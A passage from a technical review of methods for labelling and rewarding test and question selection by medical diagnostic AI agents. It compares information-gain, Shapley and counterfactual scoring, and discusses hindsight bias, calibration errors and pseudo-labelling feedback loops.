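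A comparison over five training runs isolates the effect of the labels more clearly. Accuracy averaged 93.0% for the selector trained with the labels, 87.9% for one trained without them, and 85.4% for random choice. The benefit varied by disease, and for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, random choice did slightly better than the selector trained with the labels (90.9% against 88.4%). That selector also stopped after a single step more often than the others. In one appendicitis case it selected a physical examination and laboratory tests, while the selector trained without the labels added a scan before reaching the same laboratory results.

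A gain of five points is substantial, but choosing among three broad categories is much easier than choosing among hundreds of individual tests. Each label also reflects only the next test result. Shen and colleagues start from the idea of scoring whole sequences of tests, but scoring every possible continuation is impractical. A test that is useful only in combination with a later one will therefore receive a low score.

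### Scoring a test before its result arrives

Expected information gain requires neither the diagnosis nor the result. It requires the probability of each possible result x, given what is known about this patient, and the differential that would follow:

EIG(a) = H(p) − Σ P(x | h) H(p after x)

The difficulty is in obtaining P(x | h). Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, get it from a language model. Their system, ACTMED, considers one disease at a time. For each available test, the model invents ten plausible results for the patient, and then states the probability of disease after each one. ACTMED scores the test by the average KL divergence between these new probabilities pⱼ and the current probability p:

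Score(a) = (1/M) Σ [pⱼ log(pⱼ/p) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − p))]

M is the number of invented results. The clinician carries out the test with the highest score and enters the real result, and the calculation starts again. The formula can also divide the score by a measure of the test's cost, but in the experiments every test cost the same.

The researchers chose the KL score over a reduction in entropy because they argue that entropy can favour a useless test that leaves a confident belief unchanged. With GPT-4o on hepatitis C, the KL score led to 83.9% accuracy and the entropy score to 77.0%. This difference is odd because the two scores are identical in exact Bayesian arithmetic. Suppose the probability of disease is 0.10 and a test would move it to either 0.60 or 0.02. For the average to stay at 0.10, the first result must occur about 14% of the time, and both scores are then 0.21 bits.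 If the model generates the two results equally often, the KL score rises to 0.58 bits while the entropy score drops to −0.09.

ACTMED's prompts encourage that kind of distortion by telling the model to include edge cases and outliers, and to assume that the patient may or may not have the disease. The KL score therefore probably did better because the invented results didn't occur in realistic proportions, not because entropy is a worse measure.

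The main experiments allowed three tests per patient. On hepatitis C (112 people, half of them infected), GPT-4o with ACTMED was more accurate than GPT-4o choosing tests by its own judgement (72.9%) or GPT-4o given every test result (80.7%). It also ranked infected people above healthy ones more reliably than either. On chronic kidney disease, every method was nearly perfect, so the choice of tests hardly mattered.

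On the diabetes dataset, ACTMED scored 66.8%, compared with 55.0% when the model chose its own tests and 59.2% when it had every result. But only about 35% of the patients had diabetes, so ACTMED barely beat the score of about 65% that answering "no" every time would have achieved. With every result, GPT-4o diagnosed diabetes far too often. It caught 97% of the true cases, but only 46% of its positive diagnoses were right. It still ranked patients slightly better than ACTMED did, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from fewer false alarms at the chosen cut-off, not from separating sick and healthy patients better.

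ACTMED can also stop testing early when no remaining test is likely to move the probability far enough. In its strictest setting with GPT-4o, it used an average of 2.3 tests for hepatitis, 1.7 for diabetes and 1.0 for kidney disease, with accuracies of 81.6%, 68.4% and 99.6%. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of its decisions found most of them reasonable.

A weaker language model can make the calculation useless. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that repeated samples from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often gave the same test result, which left no uncertainty to average over. The model's accuracy on hepatitis was 69.9% with ACTMED and 79.3% with all the tests. A smaller medical model generated fractional numbers of previous pregnancies.

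The same calculation can also score questions to the patient. In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a question for each disease in the differential, plus one that explores diseases not yet on the list. The system simulates a "yes" and a "no" to each question and estimates the drop in entropy. It then adjusts the score for how closely the diseases are related in the International Classification of Diseases, so that separating two subtypes of pneumonia counts for less than separating pneumonia from a heart attack.

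In one of their cases, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest, caused by an inflamed pancreas. An ordinary language model asked ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis.

Across 469 cases with some of the information removed, MedClarify's error rate was about 27 percentage points lower than that of a model that answered immediately. That comparison doesn't show how much the choice of questions helped, because the other model asked none. Wong and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information mattered by hiding it and repeating the diagnosis. Hiding laboratory findings lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, while hiding past medical history lowered it by only 1.1. These figures are averages over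 many patients, whereas a probability-change label applies to one patient at one point in the work-up.

ACTMED and MedClarify compute their scores during the work-up and don't train a selector. This is slow. With ten possible blood tests and ten invented results for each, ACTMED needs about 200 answers from the language model before the first test. A developer could instead compute the scores in advance and train a small model to predict them, which machine-learning researchers call amortisation. Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in LAVOIR, whose title refers to "amortized value of information". According to *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026), LAVOIR teaches a small model called Laya which missing information to ask for. Laya reads a text and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass, without generating text.

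### Facts that matter in combination

One-step labels undervalue findings that matter mainly in combination with others. Suppose the model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.2 at the start, 0.2 after learning fact A, 0.4 after learning fact B, and 0.8 after learning both. A question that uncovers A first gets no credit, although without A the probability would not rise above 0.4.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMed*, address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The payoff of a set of facts S is the log-probability of the correct answer given those facts:

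v(S) = log P(correct answer | question, S)

A fact's Shapley value is the amount it adds to v, averaged over every order in which the facts could arrive. In the example, using base-2 logarithms, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. B adds 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to 2, the total rise in log-probability.

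ProMed converts these values into positive weights that add up to 1 (here 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, because the conversion uses natural logarithms). The reward for a question is the total weight of the facts that it newly brings to light:

Gain(question) = Σ wᵢ × [fact i known after the question − fact i known before it]

Each bracketed term is 1 if the model's summary of the patient includes the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The developers have the model write this summary after each answer, and a second language model checks which facts the summary contains. The method therefore requires the correct answer, a complete list of the facts in the case, and a reliable checker.

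Because the Shapley values are converted to positive weights, a model would be rewarded even for uncovering a misleading result. In the patient with a false-positive D-dimer and a negative CT, the D-dimer's Shapley value is negative because the result points away from the truth, but its weight is still 0.41. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the label. It avoids penalizing a sensible test for an unlucky result, but it also means that no fact on the list can count against the question that uncovered it.

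An exact calculation would cover every subset of the facts, which for 20 facts means more than a million. Ding and colleagues instead sample random orders of the facts until the estimates stabilise. They also recompute the values during training from the model's current probabilities. Shen and colleagues froze their diagnostic model to keep the labels stable. ProMed's labels change during training, but they reflect what is informative to the model at that point.

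In the first stage of training, a search procedure explores many conversations with a simulated patient, and the model learns to imitate the best one that ended in a correct answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each question for its own gain and gives it a share of the reward for a correct final answer, in proportion to that gain.

The developers tested ProMed on exam questions with part of the patient's information removed. After full training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 55.6% of the American questions correctly, compared with 48.3% when it answered without asking anything. The fairest comparison is with a model that went through the same first stage and then received rewards only for correct answers. That model scored 54.6%, and the one-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. On Chinese exam questions the difference was much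 larger, with the fully trained model scoring 59.3% and the comparison model 51.4%.

The Shapley weights account for only part of ProMed's advantage. When every new fact counted equally, accuracy on the American questions fell by about one point, to 54.6%. For models trained on the American questions and tested on the Chinese ones, it fell from 45.5% to 42.7%. But the original model scored 44.5% on the Chinese questions before this training, so the full method gained only one point there.

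These experiments also tested a method that requires no training and chooses questions by their expected reduction in entropy. With the same Llama model, it answered 36.7% of the American questions correctly, compared with 48.3% for answering immediately. With a smaller model on the Chinese questions, it scored 43.8%, compared with 19.3% for answering immediately. The method's usefulness evidently varies a great deal with the model that supplies the probabilities.

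Counting facts suits exam questions because the examiner chose nearly every detail for a reason. A hospital record, by contrast, may contain hundreds of normal results that have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

### Following a choice to the end of the case

A developer can also score a step by what happens afterwards, without measuring changes in diagnostic probability. Peng and colleagues' CDPR does this with a counterfactual advantage, which compares the chosen action with others the policy might have taken at the same point.

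CDPR first looks for points where the policy hesitates. It samples the next action several times, and a wide spread of answers marks the point as worth examining. From there it tries up to four likely actions. For each one, it lets the policy continue the work-up four times, for at most three more steps, and then makes it commit to a diagnosis. Each continuation receives a score:

U = correct − λ₁ × tests − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × unavailable tests requested

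"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the λs set the size of the penalties. The label for the chosen action is its average score minus the average for all the actions tried:

Label(a) = Ū(a) − mean of Ū over the actions tried

Suppose the policy is choosing between D-dimer and CT. Three of the four continuations after D-dimer end in a correct diagnosis, with average penalties of 0.10, so its score is 0.65. All four continuations after CT are correct, with penalties of 0.20, so its score is 0.80. The average of the two scores is 0.725, so CT gets +0.075 and D-dimer gets −0.075. The order could reverse if the penalties were smaller for blood tests or larger for scans.

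This label can give credit to a test whose benefit appears a few steps later, and it includes costs from the start. But it needs prices and the same kind of simulated environment as other outcome rewards. It also depends on the skill of the current policy. If the policy can't yet use a test result, ordering the test will look like a waste of money.

Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 23,377 hospital cases. On 750 further cases from the same source, it diagnosed 53.1% correctly at an average cost of $36.65. The same model trained only on final correctness diagnosed 47.3% correctly at $52.30. Across three datasets, the first version averaged 47.4% at $23.52, and the version trained only on final correctness averaged 42.8% at $39.73.

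The lower cost doesn't show that labelling individual steps saves money, because the comparison model's reward ignored costs. Removing only the price penalty from CDPR left accuracy at 52.1% but more than doubled the average cost, to $79.20. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence for the step labels. But the implementation adds up all the labels in a work-up and gives every action in it the same credit, so it still rewards a wasteful test in a good work-up. ProMed, by contrast, assigns each question its own reward.

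CDPR's lower spending can also mean fewer correct diagnoses. On the hardest dataset, from a partner hospital, it got 30.1% of cases right at $16.58 per case, while a larger diagnostic agent got 34.2% right at $263.17 per case. Peng and colleagues consider CDPR's trade-off more relevant to practice, but that depends on which diagnoses it missed and how serious those conditions were.

Three physicians also rated 300 of the intermediate decisions without knowing which system had made them. CDPR scored 4.7 out of 5 for diagnostic gain, and the next-best system scored 4.0. This suggests that a policy trained without clinician labels can make choices that clinicians approve of. The ratings don't show whether the counterfactual labels were responsible, because the four competitors did not include the model trained on correctness alone.

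*EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade actions instead of relying on probabilities or repeated continuations. After each case, the model reads the whole transcript, the diagnosis score and the bill, and grades each action as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error. Another model turns the grades into written rules and stored examples for later cases, without changing any model's weights. The grades are easy to read and can reflect considerations that a probability leaves out, such as whether a cheaper test would have given the same information. But they are one model's judgements, made with access to the outcome of the case, and developers have no formula for checking them.

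The simulated patient in He and colleagues' system may also make questions look more useful than they are. If the case file doesn't contain an answer, the simulated patient generates one consistent with the true diagnosis. A question that a real patient couldn't have answered can then produce a helpful clue and earn a high grade.

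## Errors that the model passes into its own labels

A probability-change label compares two probabilities from the same model, so an error in either one ends up in the label. Random errors, such as the negative label for an unlucky D-dimer result, average out over many patients. Other errors raise or lower the label for the same test in nearly every patient, and adding patients does not remove them.

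### Credit for results that nobody could foresee

Suppose one in 50 patients with a chronic cough has a fungal infection of the lungs, and a biopsy would detect it without error. In the infected patient, the biopsy raises the probability of the true diagnosis from 0.02 to 1, so the label is 5.6 bits. In each of the other 49, it raises the probability of "no infection" from 0.98 to 1, so the label is 0.03 bits. The average is 0.14 bits, which is also the expected information gain. A selector trained on all 50 patients would learn that a biopsy is a poor first step.

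But hospitals don't biopsy everyone with a cough. If clinicians biopsied only ten of the 50, and the infected patient was among them, the average label in the records would be 0.59 bits, about four times too high. Selective labels therefore inflate the estimated value of tests that clinicians reserve for suspicious cases. Rare presentations cause a similar problem, because there are few patients to average over.

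*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measures how much better a model picks out useful findings when it can already see the results. Ling started with 320 benchmark cases and kept 181 that the model diagnosed correctly from the complete record and that contained at least six facts beyond the opening description. In the foresight condition, the model requested one piece of information at a time, and a matching program returned either one fact from the case file or nothing. In the hindsight condition, the same model read every fact in the file, but not the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. A fresh call to the model then made a diagnosis from the opening description and the facts chosen so far. Ling names the model as GPT-5.5 in the main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the more detailed appendix.

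After three steps, the model was right in 33.1% of cases when it chose evidence prospectively and in 73.5% when it chose from the completed case. In 78 cases only the diagnosis from the completed case was right, and in five only the prospective one was. The gap narrowed slowly, with figures of 42.0% and 75.7% after six steps. In the 140 cases with enough facts for twelve steps, the final figures were 47.9% and 77.1%.

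Wasted requests explain some of this. Only 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, while the rest repeated an old one or matched nothing, so three requests yielded 2.09 facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight condition to the same number of facts, its accuracy at three steps was still 63.0%. Replacing free-text requests with a menu of 103 items did not improve accuracy at three steps. Both methods reached 31.7% accuracy on 120 cases, partly because the model kept choosing menu items that returned facts it already had.

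Accuracy depended mostly on which facts the model saw, but also on their order. On 100 cases, Ling averaged accuracy over the first six diagnoses. With the foresight facts, the average was 34.3% in their original order and 43.7% after the model rearranged them. With the hindsight facts, it was 70.3% in their ranked order and 44.3% in reverse.

Two of the cases suggest different reasons for the gap. In one, a 22-year-old man had two days of pain and swelling in a finger. In hindsight, the two facts the model ranked highest were that the finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he couldn't bend its tip, and it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon. Prospectively, it diagnosed an infection. A selector could learn to request details of how the pain began. However, the model's sixth request was about injuries, and the matching program returned nothing, so the simulation was partly responsible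 for the error.

In the other case, a 50-year-old man had been coughing for two months because of Valley fever, a fungal infection. The top-ranked fact was a pathology report describing the fungus in his tissue, and the second was that he had been hiking near Phoenix. Asking about travel is a reasonable early step for a cough, but a biopsy usually is not. A label computed from the completed record could give high credit to both facts without showing which was worth seeking at the time.

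Ling's hindsight rankings contain information that the model failed to use when it chose for itself, which is a reason to expect that a selector could learn from them. Shen and colleagues' five-point gain from training on realised changes also supports this expectation. But Ling did not train a selector on the rankings, so the study doesn't show whether such training helps or harms. The 40-point gap is not an estimate of the possible improvement, because part of it comes from seeing results that no selector could have predicted. The gap also applies only to cases that the model could solve from the full record.

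On 59 cases that Ling gave to four models, the gap after three steps ranged from 8.5 to 23.7 points. The smallest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, could have been due to chance. Better questioning can close part of the gap without hindsight. On 200 other cases, a questioning procedure called REFINE raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 23.5% to 38.0%, compared with 53.0% for hindsight selection.

Hindsight can also enter through the opening description of the patient. Developers often take it from a discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients admitted to an American hospital and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 50 groups. The models were right for 25.4% of patients with a description from triage records and earlier medical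 history, 39.7% with a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

Deleting the names of diagnoses left the differences unchanged, because words that hinted at the diagnosis remained, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). The differences are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail may have come from the history that the emergency physician took when the patient arrived, which the hospital's data did not include.

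An opening description that gives away the answer makes later tests look less useful. Suppose hindsight in the text raises the starting probability of the true diagnosis from 0.25 to 0.45, and a scan then brings it to 0.90. The scan's label should be 1.85 bits but is only 1 bit. To avoid this error, the opening description should use only what staff had recorded by the time it describes.

Simulated test results also distort labels. Zhu and colleagues found that general-purpose language models acting as simulators kept only 16–62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, so labels based on their results would probably undervalue blood tests. Telling a simulator the diagnosis hardly changed how strongly its laboratory results pointed to that diagnosis.

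The direct way to handle unforeseeable results is to score a test by its expected information gain. But that score uses neither a real result nor a confirmed diagnosis, so it relies more on the model's own probabilities.

### Overconfidence and the second test

Suppose a positive first test should raise the probability of a pulmonary embolism from 0.20 to 0.60, but an overconfident model raises it to 0.95. A second test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the model updates correctly on its result using Bayes' rule. As before, the label is the change in the probability of the patient's true state.

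| Patient and second result | Share of patients with a positive first test | Label from a calibrated model | Label from the overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, positive | 54% | +0.33 | +0.04 |
| Embolism, negative | 6% | −0.46 | −0.27 |
| No embolism, negative | 36% | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| No embolism, positive | 4% | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Average | | +0.30 | +0.10 |

In the largest group, patients with an embolism and a positive second test, the second test's label is close to zero because the model's probability is already 0.95 and can barely rise. The test's average label across all patients falls by two-thirds, although the test is as good as before and the model interprets it correctly. A selector trained on these labels would tend to skip the second test, even though 40% of the patients given a probability of 0.95 don't have an embolism.

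Logarithmic labels err in the opposite direction, rising on average from 0.51 bits with the calibrated model to 0.85 bits with the overconfident one. They rise because the overconfident model gives patients without an embolism only a 5% chance of being free of one, and an increase from 5% is a large ratio. Expected information gain falls from 0.51 to 0.12 bits because the model computes it as if only 5% of the patients had no embolism. A developer who switches to expected information gain to avoid hindsight therefore needs a better-calibrated model than before.

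Logarithmic labels also become arbitrary when a model gives the true diagnosis a probability of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ling replaced such zeros with one in a million, so a rise from zero to 0.5 counts as 18.9 bits. With one in a billion, the same rise would count as 28.9 bits. Changing the replacement value moved some of Ling's averages by more than a bit, over twice the expected gain of the CT scan in the earlier embolism example.

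Recent measurements suggest that calibration depends heavily on the task. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that, like Laya, returns probabilities instead of text. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.03 to 0.06 on two sets of medical exam questions and a set of diagnostic vignettes, but 0.286 on deaths in hospital. The model was very good at ranking patients by risk of death, but it predicted an average risk of 31.2% when 2.6% of them died.

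*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of this kind on 86 tasks. Each model's median calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.07 on text and between 0.11 and 0.17 on images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions was overconfident on images, where only about 80% of its most confident answers were correct. A developer might therefore get reasonable labels for a written radiology report but poor ones for the scan itself.

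Recalibration can correct much of this error cheaply. Lee and colleagues fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to patients whose outcomes they knew:

log-odds after correction = a × original log-odds + b

This correction reduced the error for hospital deaths from 0.286 to 0.007, and 50 patients were enough to reduce it to about 0.03. But the correction may not carry over to other tasks. An adjustment fitted to one set of exam questions increased the error on diagnostic cases from 0.071 to 0.112.

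A work-up also needs calibrated probabilities at every step, and a correction fitted to complete records may be wrong for patients who have given only a history. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, applying the same correction to every probability can't change which test gets the highest label for a given patient at a given step, as long as *a* is positive. But it does change the sizes of the labels, so it can change which test has the highest label on average.

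### Evidence given the wrong weight

Even a model that is calibrated on average can give too much weight to one finding and too little to another. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, using 1,050 published case reports. They split each report into about 26 findings and revealed them one at a time in a fixed order. After each finding, the model either waited or committed to one of ten diagnoses.

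To judge whether the model had waited long enough, the researchers needed to know when the evidence became sufficient. Three other language models independently marked the first finding that ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. On average, this point came after 21 findings. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases, and the majority judged the marked point accurate in 94% of them. The marked points are therefore plausible, but they mostly reflect the judgement of language models.

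All nine models in the study often committed to a diagnosis at the wrong time. They answered too early in between 15.8% of cases (Kimi K2.5) and 99.1% (the smallest Qwen model). Turning on step-by-step reasoning in seven of the models raised this share to at least 94% in each. Lack of knowledge wasn't the main cause, since models that had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

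Calibration was also far worse than in the tests on exam questions. With reasoning turned off, the calibration error across all steps ranged from 0.31 to 0.78 for the seven models. The test set excluded easy cases, so these figures probably overstate the problem in routine care. They are still more relevant to labelling than the exam results, because a training procedure uses the model's probabilities at these intermediate steps.

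Feng and colleagues then changed the evidence in ways that should have made little or no difference. When they reordered the findings that came before the sufficient point, the final outcome changed in 29–53% of comparisons, depending on the model. Much of this came from models that committed before they had received all the findings. When both versions reached the sufficient point, the probabilities were nearly the same, but the outcomes differed in 6–21% of cases for eight of the nine models. A label based on the probabilities would miss this difference in how the models acted.

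In another test, one version of a case repeated an earlier finding and another added an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the weather. Neither supplied new information, but the models' next responses differed in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. If repetition also changes the models' probabilities, training could reward a selector for ordering the same test twice.

Misleading findings had a more lasting effect. For each of 318 cases, the researchers wrote a weak and a strong finding that favoured the same wrong diagnosis. One patient had lost his hearing because of a ball of fungus in his middle ear, and the inserted finding was an ear-pressure test that suggested trapped fluid. This result could reasonably raise the probability of trapped fluid at first, but it should hardly have mattered once a later tissue sample showed the fungus.

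Even after seeing all the evidence in the 318 cases, the models gave the wrong diagnosis 4 to 13 percentage points more probability with the strong finding than with the weak one. For eight of the nine models, the strong finding also lowered final accuracy by 7 to 27 points. In a labelling procedure, such an early misreading would affect the label of every later test, because each label starts from the probability that the previous results produced.

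These experiments presented findings in a fixed order, so they don't show which tests the models would have chosen. Ling's data come closer to showing this. Over the first three foresight requests, the probabilities moved by an average of 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between the old and new differentials). They moved only slightly more with hindsight facts, by 0.63 bits. But the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 0.08 with the foresight facts and by 0.30 with the hindsight facts. A large movement is therefore weak evidence that a finding was useful, unless the label also accounts for the movement's direction.

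One of Ling's patients had silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. After the model learned that he had no fever, chest pain, wheeze or cough, and that exertion made his breathlessness worse, its differential changed by 0.86 bits, but the probability it gave to silicosis fell by 0.05. A score based only on the size of the change would reward this, whereas Shen and colleagues' labels would penalise it because they use the confirmed diagnosis.

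Some of the probability changes were unrelated to the evidence. When Ling had the model read identical evidence again, its leading diagnosis changed in 37.5–52.9% of cases, and the probabilities moved by an average of 0.37 to 0.45 bits. In a separate check of 120 readings, the leading diagnosis changed about a quarter of the time. This error is at least partly random, so a developer can reduce it by averaging several readings. Averaging four independent readings would halve its typical size, but would increase the number of readings needed to label one path through a 20-result case from 211 to 844.

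Averaging doesn't help with a finding that the model consistently misreads, so Feng and colleagues added a separate checking step. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis, and another must quote the findings in the patient's record that favour it over the alternatives. Both calls receive reference pages, compiled from other case reports, on how to tell similar diseases apart. A program then checks that the quoted passages exist in the record. If the checks fail, the system waits for more evidence.

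The full system raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points in five models. Reordering the findings changed 28.5–44.5% of diagnoses without the system and 0.9–4.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, largely because it answered cases it had previously left unanswered. Removing the reference pages lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the checking call lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0, so outside knowledge evidently helped more than a second opinion from the same model. The system made diagnoses and did not label tests, but a developer could require a similar citation before accepting a large label.

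### Blind spots that repeated training can entrench

If a labelling model has not learned the link between a particular antibody and a disease, its probability for the disease does not change after the antibody result, so the test gets a label of zero in every patient. The selector then learns to order the test less often. If the next round of training uses cases that the selector investigated, few of them will contain an antibody result, and the labelling model will have even fewer examples from which to learn the link.

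Machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related loop called pseudo-labelling. As *Pseudo-Label Selection is a Decision Problem* (Rodemann, 2023) describes it, a developer fits a model to a small set of labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for unlabelled ones, adds the prediction that scores best on some criterion (often confidence) to the training data, and fits the model again. If the first model is confident and wrong, its error becomes training data for the second, which then has more apparent evidence for the error, a problem researchers call confirmation bias.

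The comparison with diagnosis is imperfect because the diagnosis in Shen and colleagues' method comes from the hospital record, so the model can't confirm its own wrong diagnosis. It can still entrench a wrong estimate of a test's value. Freezing the diagnostic model stops the estimate from getting worse during training but also preserves any blind spot the model started with. ProMed recomputes its values as the model changes, so the model can learn what a finding means, but new errors can also feed back into the labels. Expected information gain offers the least protection because its calculation doesn't use a confirmed diagnosis.

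The loop closes faster when the training procedure favours high-scoring tests more strictly. Suppose a useful test is mistakenly labelled zero, while a competing test doubles the probability of the true diagnosis. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, the useful test still gets a third of the target at a temperature of 1, so the selector keeps ordering it fairly often. At a temperature of 0.1, its share falls to about one in a thousand, and almost no new results will come in to correct the mistake.

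Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, gives a related reason not to round probabilities into firm labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a blood marker differs between ill and healthy patients but has only a model's probabilities of illness. Half the patients have a calibrated probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Rounding these to "ill" and "healthy" mislabels one patient in ten in each group, so a true difference of 10 units looks like 8, and the marker seems less informative than it is. Using the probabilities directly avoids this underestimate. If they are wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the resulting error in this example is at most 12.5% of the true difference, according to Kurbucz's formula.

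Rodemann's remedy changes which pseudo-labels enter the training data. Instead of relying on the single best-fitting model, the method approximates an average over all plausible versions of it:

Score = ℓ(θ̂) − ½ log |I(θ̂)|

Here ℓ(θ̂) measures how well the fitted model explains the data, including the proposed pseudo-label, and I(θ̂) measures how sharply the fit worsens when the model's parameters change. The second term lowers the score of a pseudo-label that is plausible only for a narrow range of parameter values. In Rodemann's experiments, this method did better than the usual methods on data that tend to mislead the first model.

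Rodemann used simulated data and real datasets with fairly simple models, and Kurbucz used simulations and census data on income. Neither worked with diagnostic agents, so the claim that a medical selector would entrench its blind spots is an inference from the mechanism. We can't estimate the size of the effect from these papers. A direct experiment would train a selector for several rounds on its own work-ups and record whether it stops choosing tests of known value.

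The evidence for the blind spots themselves is better. The best of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested could barely recognise a pulmonary embolism on CT. Given one patient with an embolism and one without, it would rate the patient with the embolism as more likely to have one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a developer used such a model to label tests from the raw images, a CT scan ordered to look for an embolism would get almost no credit for diagnosing one.

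A separate labelling model breaks the loop if it understands the finding. Ling had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the facts in 80 cases in place of DeepSeek. They chose the same top fact as DeepSeek in 67.5% and 72.5% of cases respectively, while DeepSeek matched its own earlier choice about 80% of the time. When DeepSeek diagnosed the patients from the other models' top three facts, it was right in 73.8% and 72.5% of cases, close to the 76.0% it achieved with its own top three on a set of 100 cases. The rankings were largely interchangeable, which makes random errors less of a concern, but models that learned from similar text may also have similar gaps.

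Ensembles, which combine several models, have the same weakness. Averaging the models' labels reduces the random part of the error, and clinicians can use disagreement between the models to find doubtful labels. But Kurbucz found that the random variation from an ensemble does not by itself correct a bias, because the variation is unrelated to which group each person really belongs to. For example, if none of five models can interpret an antibody result, all five will label the test worthless.

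### Checks against known diagnoses

A developer can use cases with confirmed diagnoses to check whether findings with high labels correct mistakes. Ling did this with the hindsight rankings. In 114 cases, the model was wrong after three requests and had not found the top-ranked fact. Adding that fact corrected 19 of the diagnoses, while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 6.

A later experiment used 33 cases and added facts at five different points in the work-up. The top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than a control fact did, and the third-ranked fact 10 points more often. The size of the benefit differed between the two experiments, but in both, the ranking contained diagnostic information. In the Valley fever case, adding either the pathology report or the hiking trip corrected the diagnosis at all five points. Adding the third-ranked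 fact, a positive stain for fungus, produced a diagnosis of the wrong fungal infection every time.

This check can't find a blind spot if the same model ranks the facts and makes the diagnosis, because a finding that the model misinterprets will rank low and also fail to correct the diagnosis. Published sensitivities and specificities provide an independent standard. In the earlier embolism example, a CT scan had an expected gain of about 0.44 bits. If a model's logarithmic labels for CT average close to zero across many such patients, the model is probably misinterpreting the results. Published figures exist for established tests, but rarely for a particular question about a patient's history.

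Clinicians' records also offer some protection, because they contain results for tests that the selector would have skipped but a clinician had another reason to order. A developer who keeps adding these records to the training data, rather than training only on the selector's own work-ups, can continue to measure those tests and correct their labels when the diagnostic model improves.

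## What clinicians weigh that probability changes leave out

Before ordering a test, a clinician considers the harm of missing the disease, the test's cost and risk, the time it takes, whether the result would change the treatment, and what the patient wants. Labels based on a model's probability changes leave these out, even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### A scan for aortic dissection

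Aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, and it can quickly be fatal. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 2% probability of dissection, and a scan has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%. That accuracy is realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy of transesophageal echocardiography, helical computed tomography, and magnetic resonance imaging* (2006) pooled 16 studies with a total of 1,139 patients and found sensitivities of 98–100% and specificities of 95–98%.

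About 93% of such patients test negative, and a negative result lowers the probability of dissection from 0.02 to 0.0004. For a patient without a dissection, this raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.9996, so the scan's label is just under 0.02. The average label over all patients and results is only 0.01. The expected information gain is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.44 bits for the CT scan in the earlier embolism example.

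Suppose a missed dissection carries a loss of 1,000 units, the scan 5, a false alarm 10, and a detected case nothing further.

| Source of loss | No scan | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| The scan itself | 0 | 5 |
| Missed dissections | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 |
| Expected loss per patient | 20 | 5.89 |

Scanning cuts the expected loss from 20 to about 5.9. The difference of 14.1 units is the scan's value of information after subtracting the scan's cost. If missing the disease caused a loss of only 10 units, as it might for a mild infection, the expected loss would be 0.2 without the scan and 5.5 with it, so scanning would not be worthwhile. But the probabilities would be the same in both cases, so the labels would be the same too.

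A question can also be informative but have no value. Suppose the other 98% of the probability is split equally between acid reflux and muscle pain, and the doctor would send both groups of patients home with the same advice. A question that separates the two with 80% accuracy, but gives no information about dissection, has an expected information gain of 0.27 bits. That is more than three times the scan's gain, even though the answer would not change what the doctor does. A policy that chose by information alone would ask this question first, and with a limited number of steps it might never reach the scan.

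Multiplying each probability by the danger of the disease restores some of the missing information. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is reflux, at 52%. Dissection has a probability of only 4%, but half of the patients with it die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Among 1,000 such patients, dissection would account for 20 of about 56 deaths and cardiac arrests. They add that choosing what to do still requires a decision analysis that includes treatment effects, the costs of testing and patients' preferences.

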